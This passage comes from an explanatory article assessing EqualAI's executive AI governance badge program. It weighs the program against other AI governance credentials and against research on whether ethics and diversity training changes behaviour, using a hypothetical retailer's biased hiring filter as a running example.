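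The white paper's advice on people is more specific. It recommends "one senior executive who is ultimately responsible for AI governance", with a committee to hold that person accountable. According to a passage quoted by Techstrong.ai, this executive must be able to make decisions "that may be unpopular at the time". At the retailer, that could mean suspending the filter just before the holiday hiring season. A manager in the recruiting department would find this very hard to do, which is a good argument for choosing someone more senior.

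The white paper also advises companies to seek outside feedback, including from underrepresented groups, and to encourage every employee to report possible harms. It suggests tying recognition, pay and promotion to reducing AI risk. Axios mentions bonuses as a way to involve employees outside the technical teams. This is probably the most useful suggestion in the paper, because staff may otherwise gain nothing by preventing harm to outsiders. The details would matter, though, because if the retailer paid a bonus for a low number of reported incidents, its staff would have a reason not to report them.

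According to the white paper, companies should not aim for zero risk, which is impossible, or wait for regulators, since national agreement on standards was "not imminent". Vogel made the same case in commercial terms in Potter's *Companies establish standards to build trust in artificial intelligence*, saying the framework would help companies earn trust and avoid lawsuits, prosecutions and terrible headlines. EqualAI cited a January 2023 Cisco survey in which 65% of consumers said they had lost trust in organizations over their use of AI. The survey measured opinions, however, and people often keep buying from companies they say they distrust.

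### Did companies need another framework?

Axios pointed out that more than 40 organizations, frameworks and policy papers already addressed the same subject, among them the OECD's AI principles, the Partnership on AI and the policies of large technology companies. EqualAI's paper might complement them "or simply add to the clutter". The field was already crowded in 2022, when Firth-Butterfield and Vogel, EqualAI's leader, wrote a World Economic Forum article that listed frameworks from the software industry's trade association, the US Government Accountability Office and NIST before turning to EqualAI's five pillars.

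Vogel told Axios that the NIST framework takes companies much of the way toward operationalization (turning general guidance into daily work), but "not all of the way". Her reply is reasonable but incomplete. NIST wrote its framework for organizations of every kind, so it leaves each one to decide who should have the final say and how to reward staff. The white paper has suggestions on both. The retailer would still have to decide what difference in pass rates is too large and how often to measure it, which are also questions of operationalization. The large technology companies with co-authors on the paper already had their own policies, so they probably needed it less than a company like PepsiCo did.

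### The second paper

RAND published a second paper, *Steps Toward AI Governance* (Yeung, Huang and colleagues, 2025), on February 20, 2025, as the proceedings of the 2024 summit. EqualAI's summit page calls it "forthcoming". The paper reports what participants said about measuring whether AI governance works. Vogel is one of the seven authors, but the participating companies are not credited as co-authors this time.

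Yeung and colleagues found both technical and organizational difficulties. Participants were unsure how rigorous outside evaluations of AI models are, and they struggled with how much uses and levels of risk differ. The retailer would recognize both problems, because it cannot easily judge the vendor's test report, and a measure that suits a hiring filter may be useless for software that orders stock. Within an organization, conflicting goals can discourage people from investing in governance. For example, a recruiting manager who has to fill 200 jobs by November has little reason to pause the filter for another test. Yeung and colleagues also consider company culture crucial to whether governance standards take hold.

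These findings partly support Axios's doubt. A year after the white paper listed metrics as one of its six pillars, executives close to the program were still discussing what to measure and why their companies would not pay for it. They were probably still ahead of most companies. In its 2026 board playbook, EqualAI reports that 36% of boards had adopted an AI governance framework but only 6% had set metrics for management to report on. The playbook recommends the 2023 white paper to directors but leaves the RAND proceedings off its list of resources, although the proceedings deal more directly with that gap. No paper from the 2025 summit is publicly known.

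## What does the badge certify, and is there evidence that the program works?

Executives who complete the program earn what EqualAI calls a "badge of certification for learning best practices for AI governance". The badge certifies that a person took the course. EqualAI mentions no exam, so the badge is weak evidence of how much that person understood and weaker evidence of how their employer behaves.

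EqualAI would have to test the retailer's head of human resources to vouch for her knowledge. Vouching for the retailer would mean examining its records to find out who approved the hiring filter, who tested it and what happened when an applicant complained. Vouching for the filter would mean running applications through it and studying the results. EqualAI doesn't list any of these checks as a condition of the badge, so the head of human resources could hold it while the filter still passes 48 applicants from one group for every 30 from the other.

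Firth-Butterfield and Vogel called the course a "badge certification programme" in their 2022 article for the World Economic Forum, and Crouse called it a "certification track". Both phrases are accurate, because a person can be certified, but a customer who hears that a company's AI leaders are certified may well assume that somebody has checked the company's AI.

### Brands, founding members and seals

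EqualAI encourages that assumption with its promise about participants' brands. Read generously, the promise means that an executive returns to work and improves the company's practices, which then improves its reputation. Digital IT News doesn't mention any such improvement in its report on the 2024 summit, where it credits the program with training executives and letting their brands "be recognized for their responsible and trustworthy practices". Nobody is known to inspect those practices first. A company could therefore gain the reputation before changing anything, and it would have no claim to it once the executive took a job elsewhere.

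EqualAI may have planned a stronger credential. It offers founding members the chance to help establish a certification, and lists this separately from their invitations to the badge program. The badge had probably existed for more than a year by then, so there would have been little left to establish. The offer may refer to a certification for companies, though it could also be old text that nobody removed. No such certification from EqualAI is publicly known.

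Vogel did not present the badge as a public seal of approval when asked about such seals in August 2023, just before the September cohort. In Washington AI Network's *Episode 2* (2023), the host, Tammy Haddad, asked how job applicants would know whether to trust an employer's AI, and whether there would be a sticker like the Good Housekeeping seal or LEED certification for green buildings. "Eventually there will be seals," Vogel replied. She said that companies, governments and intergovernmental organizations were working on them, but that "we don't have time to wait".

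Vogel then gave an example of what people need to know in the meantime. A doctor using AI to screen for cancer has to know which patients the developer tested it on. If those patients were mostly white men, a high success rate could hide missed cancers in everyone else. An executive's training record can't provide that information about a system. In Pondering AI's *Policy and Practice with Miriam Vogel*, she said there were "no clear standards" for demonstrating how an AI system was tested and for whom. This may be partly why EqualAI chose to certify learning, because it had few agreed requirements to check a company against when it designed the course.

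### How the badge compares with other credentials

Companies now have other options, including the AI Governance Professional certification (AIGP) from IAPP, a professional association that began in the privacy field. Like the badge, the AIGP is for individuals, but they have to pass a test to earn it. According to IAPP's *AIGP Exam*, candidates have two and three-quarter hours to answer 100 questions, at a test center or online. The exam costs $799, or $649 for members. Certification lasts two years, and to renew it, holders need 20 credits of continuing education and must pay a maintenance fee, which membership covers. IAPP's *Certification Continuing Professional Education Policy* (2025) applies the same renewal rules to its privacy certifications.

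Diligent, a company that sells governance software, has a credential closer to EqualAI's. Its institute gives directors and executives a digital badge for completing four online courses with quizzes and case studies, which take about 15 hours. Diligent Institute's *AI Ethics & Board Oversight Certification* also offers sample wording for announcing the credential in a proxy statement, the document a company sends shareholders before they vote. Here too, a person's training becomes part of a company's public image, although shareholders would at least learn which director took the course.

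The Responsible AI Institute, another nonprofit, gives its badges to organizations. According to its *Verification Badges*, an organization assesses its own AI governance, puts the institute's framework into practice, trains staff and then undergoes independent verification. The institute lists successful organizations in a public registry and can revoke a badge if an organization stops meeting the standards. It also has a separate program, TrustX, for verifying individual AI agents and systems. One of its four certification levels, "Executive", is for "organizational leaders", so the distinction between certifying people and certifying organizations is not entirely clear even here.

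Vogel is also connected to this issuer, the Responsible AI Institute, which named her to its executive board in an undated announcement. In it, the institute described its ambition to become a "world-leading AI Certification authority". A Brookings Institution biography, written while she chaired the government's National AI Advisory Committee, also lists the board seat. It is unclear whether she still holds it. The appointment suggests that she knew the difference between training an executive and certifying an organization, and saw a use for both.

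ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for the management systems organizations use to control their AI. Outside certification bodies audit companies against it. The Datatech Times' *Vocalbeats.AI wins ISO/IEC 42001 certification for AI governance* (2026) reports that a Singapore app developer received its certificate from TÜV SÜD, a testing and inspection company. These certificates normally last three years, with smaller audits in between.

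| Credential | Who earns it | What the issuer checks | Who does the checking | Does it expire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EqualAI badge | Senior executives | Completion of the course; no exam mentioned | EqualAI | No expiry stated |
| AIGP | Individuals | Knowledge, through a 100-question exam | IAPP, through the testing company Pearson VUE | Yes, after two years unless renewed |
| Diligent certification | Directors and executives | Completion of four courses with quizzes | Diligent Institute | No expiry stated |
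| Responsible AI Institute badge | Organizations | The organization's AI governance program | An independent verifier, not named | Yes, after a period set by contract; revocable |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Organizations | The management system for AI | An outside certification body | Yes, normally after three years |

The EqualAI badge and the Diligent certification have the lightest requirements, judging by the published terms. That is reasonable for a course meant to bring busy executives together, but it limits what anyone else can conclude from the badge. If the retailer were hiring someone to run its AI governance, it would learn more about a candidate's knowledge from the AIGP. If it were choosing a vendor, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would show that an auditor had looked at how the vendor manages AI. The retailer would still have to test the hiring filter, because a company with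 well-kept procedures can sell a product that works badly for people with career breaks.

Whether a credential expires matters more in AI governance than in most fields. An executive who took the course in 2021 learned about AI governance before ChatGPT existed. She may have kept up since, but EqualAI has no published requirement that she do so.

### What participants and outsiders say

Participants who have commented publicly like the program. Meghna Sinha of Verizon said the sessions had "actually shaped…how to prioritize all of the problems we have to solve". Reggie Townsend of SAS valued learning from pioneers and from fellow leaders with similar problems, and called it "invaluable for accelerating our Ethical AI initiative". Mukesh Dalal said it had been important for Stanley Black & Decker to start its work on responsible AI with the program's support. All three comments come from the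 page where EqualAI was recruiting for its next cohort.

The most senior endorsement is from Athina Kanioura, PepsiCo's chief strategy and transformation officer. She told Digital IT News that the program continued to "drive substantial impact at PepsiCo and beyond", but she didn't give an example. It would be useful to know whether PepsiCo had dropped a product, rewritten a contract or hired someone as a result.

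All of them except Dalal worked for corporate members of EqualAI, and Townsend joined its board. The participants may still have been sincere. Sinha's remark is fairly specific, and busy executives have little reason to praise a course that wasted their time. But EqualAI chose which remarks to publish, and it would be unlikely to feature a participant who found the sessions lacking in substance on its website.

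Testimonials are decent evidence of what the course is like. They suggest that participants met people they wanted to meet, and perhaps that some changed their plans, but they can't show what those executives would have done without the course. Someone who signs up for a course on AI governance probably works at a company that already took the subject seriously. SAS, for example, already had a data ethics practice, which Townsend directed.

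An evaluator could avoid this problem at modest cost. If a cohort had more applicants than places, EqualAI could choose participants by lottery and ask the other applicants to wait for the next cohort. A year later, the evaluator could compare how many companies in each group had listed their AI systems, named a responsible executive, or changed or withdrawn a system after a test. No outside evaluation of the program is publicly known.

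There is little independent comment on the program. The doubt Axios raised in 2023 was about the participants' white paper, not the teaching. There is also no public record of a government, university or company modeling its own program on this one.

### What studies of similar training found

Without an evaluation of the program itself, the next best evidence comes from studies of training that partly resembles it. Chang, Milkman and colleagues (2019) tested a course on stereotypes and bias, EqualAI's original subject, in *The mixed effects of online diversity training*. A large global organization invited 10,983 salaried employees, and 3,016 of them began the training, which took about an hour. The researchers randomly assigned these participants to the bias course or to a similar-looking course on psychological safety and active listening.

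At the end of the session, employees who had taken the bias training expressed more support for women, stronger intentions to act inclusively and more willingness to admit their own biases. The differences were about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations. An effect of 0.15 would move an employee from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Some employees may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

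Chang and colleagues then looked at employees' behavior. Over the following months, the organization invited employees to pick colleagues to mentor over coffee, nominate someone for an award, and volunteer for a phone call with a new hire, with no visible link to the training. Overall, the bias training had no significant effect on the number of women that employees picked or nominated, or on their willingness to talk to a female new hire compared with a male one. Women in the United States did pick more women for the coffee meetings, about one extra for every five women trained, largely because they sought out senior colleagues. US employees also nominated slightly more colleagues from racial minorities. But men, whom employers usually most want to influence, mostly behaved as before.

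This is a reason not to treat Sinha's changed priorities as changed conduct, though it applies only partly to the badge program. The program has about seven sessions, while Chang and colleagues tested a single session and called for studies of programs that last weeks or months. They also found that behavior changed most in groups that already supported women. Executives who volunteer for the badge presumably already support its aims, which is mildly encouraging. But the women who arranged those coffee meetings had something to gain, while an executive who suspends a hiring filter in the busy season may be held responsible for the delay.

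Some evidence suggests that longer courses work better. *Expanding Workplace Inclusion of Employees Who Are Parents of Children with Disabilities* cites a meta-analysis of 260 samples in which the most effective diversity training ran over several sessions, used varied methods and taught skills as well as awareness. *Competence development among healthcare professionals through an online diversity training*, a review of 23 studies, found benefits in all but three, with some effects stronger in longer courses. Many of the benefits were self-reported. EqualAI's program also runs over several sessions, but it is harder to judge whether it teaches skills, because the 2023 session list doesn't mention exercises.

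The most hopeful study comes from finance. In 2010, the American exam for investment advisers changed to include fewer questions on rules and ethics and more on technical material. *Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) compared advisers who had passed different versions but worked for the same employer in the same place and year. Those who had taken the version with more ethics questions were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct. The study drew on data about nearly 1.2 million people, according to Compliance Today (2020).

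Kowaleski and colleagues measured conduct, so their result is more valuable than a survey of attitudes. Sutherland told MIT Sloan that ethics training can make people value their reputation more and feel worse about misconduct. But the advisers in the study had to prepare for a compulsory exam and worked in an industry that records individual misconduct. The badge program is voluntary, has no known exam, and deals with harms that may never be traced to one executive. The result therefore supports the AIGP more than the badge, and it gives EqualAI a fairly good reason to add a test.

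Research on AI ethics training is closer in subject but provides less evidence about conduct. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), small groups discussed the ethics of technology design with AI agents, and participants reported becoming more aware of ethical issues. One said that simply having the chance to discuss ethics had this effect. That agrees with what badge holders say about learning from peers, but it is also self-reported. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) describes eleven three-hour pilot sessions that combined a lecture with group exercises such as a mock ethics review. The participants were ethics reviewers, researchers, engineers, students and policymakers, and none of the groups consisted of company executives.

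EqualAI is not alone in lacking good evidence. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Of these, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments.

### The case for training executives anyway

The same review contains the best argument for EqualAI's approach of training executives. More than 120 of the 161 papers reported that companies gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. In regulated fields such as finance and human resources, companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided the support or experts to carry it out. Training staff does little to fix this. An analyst at the retailer may know how to compare pass rates but have no time to do it and no power to switch off the filter when the result is bad.

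An executive can give the analyst both. Executives set budgets, decide whose approval a product needs and choose what counts toward a bonus. When Vogel listed the essentials of "good AI hygiene" for Washington AI Network, she put a general framework first and a responsible person in the company's top leadership second. She told Fox Business in 2026 that most of the work is "not rocket science, it's leadership and good governance just applied to AI". Studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed offer some support for her view. In one, some developers made fairness testing a habit, especially where their organizations explicitly supported it. In others, companies judged employees partly on how good their documentation was, which kept them working on it.

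But Vogel's remark understates the importance of the technical side. More than 120 papers in the review also found that people doing responsible AI work lacked expertise or training. Some tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded a person's sex, which often fails because other data can reveal it. Others ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding them, then picked some to defend the model. An executive who is shown a reassuring chart from a fairness test needs to know enough to ask who chose the measure and why. If the badge program teaches executives to ask this, it could improve the staff's work as well as their funding.

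The program's value has probably also changed since 2021. Deng and colleagues found that people in industry became much more aware of responsible AI over the period they studied, while knowledge and organizational support lagged behind. A course that mainly persuades executives to care about responsible AI would have been more useful in its first year than now. Today's participants are more likely to need help with decisions that cost money, such as how many people to assign to testing and when to delay a launch.
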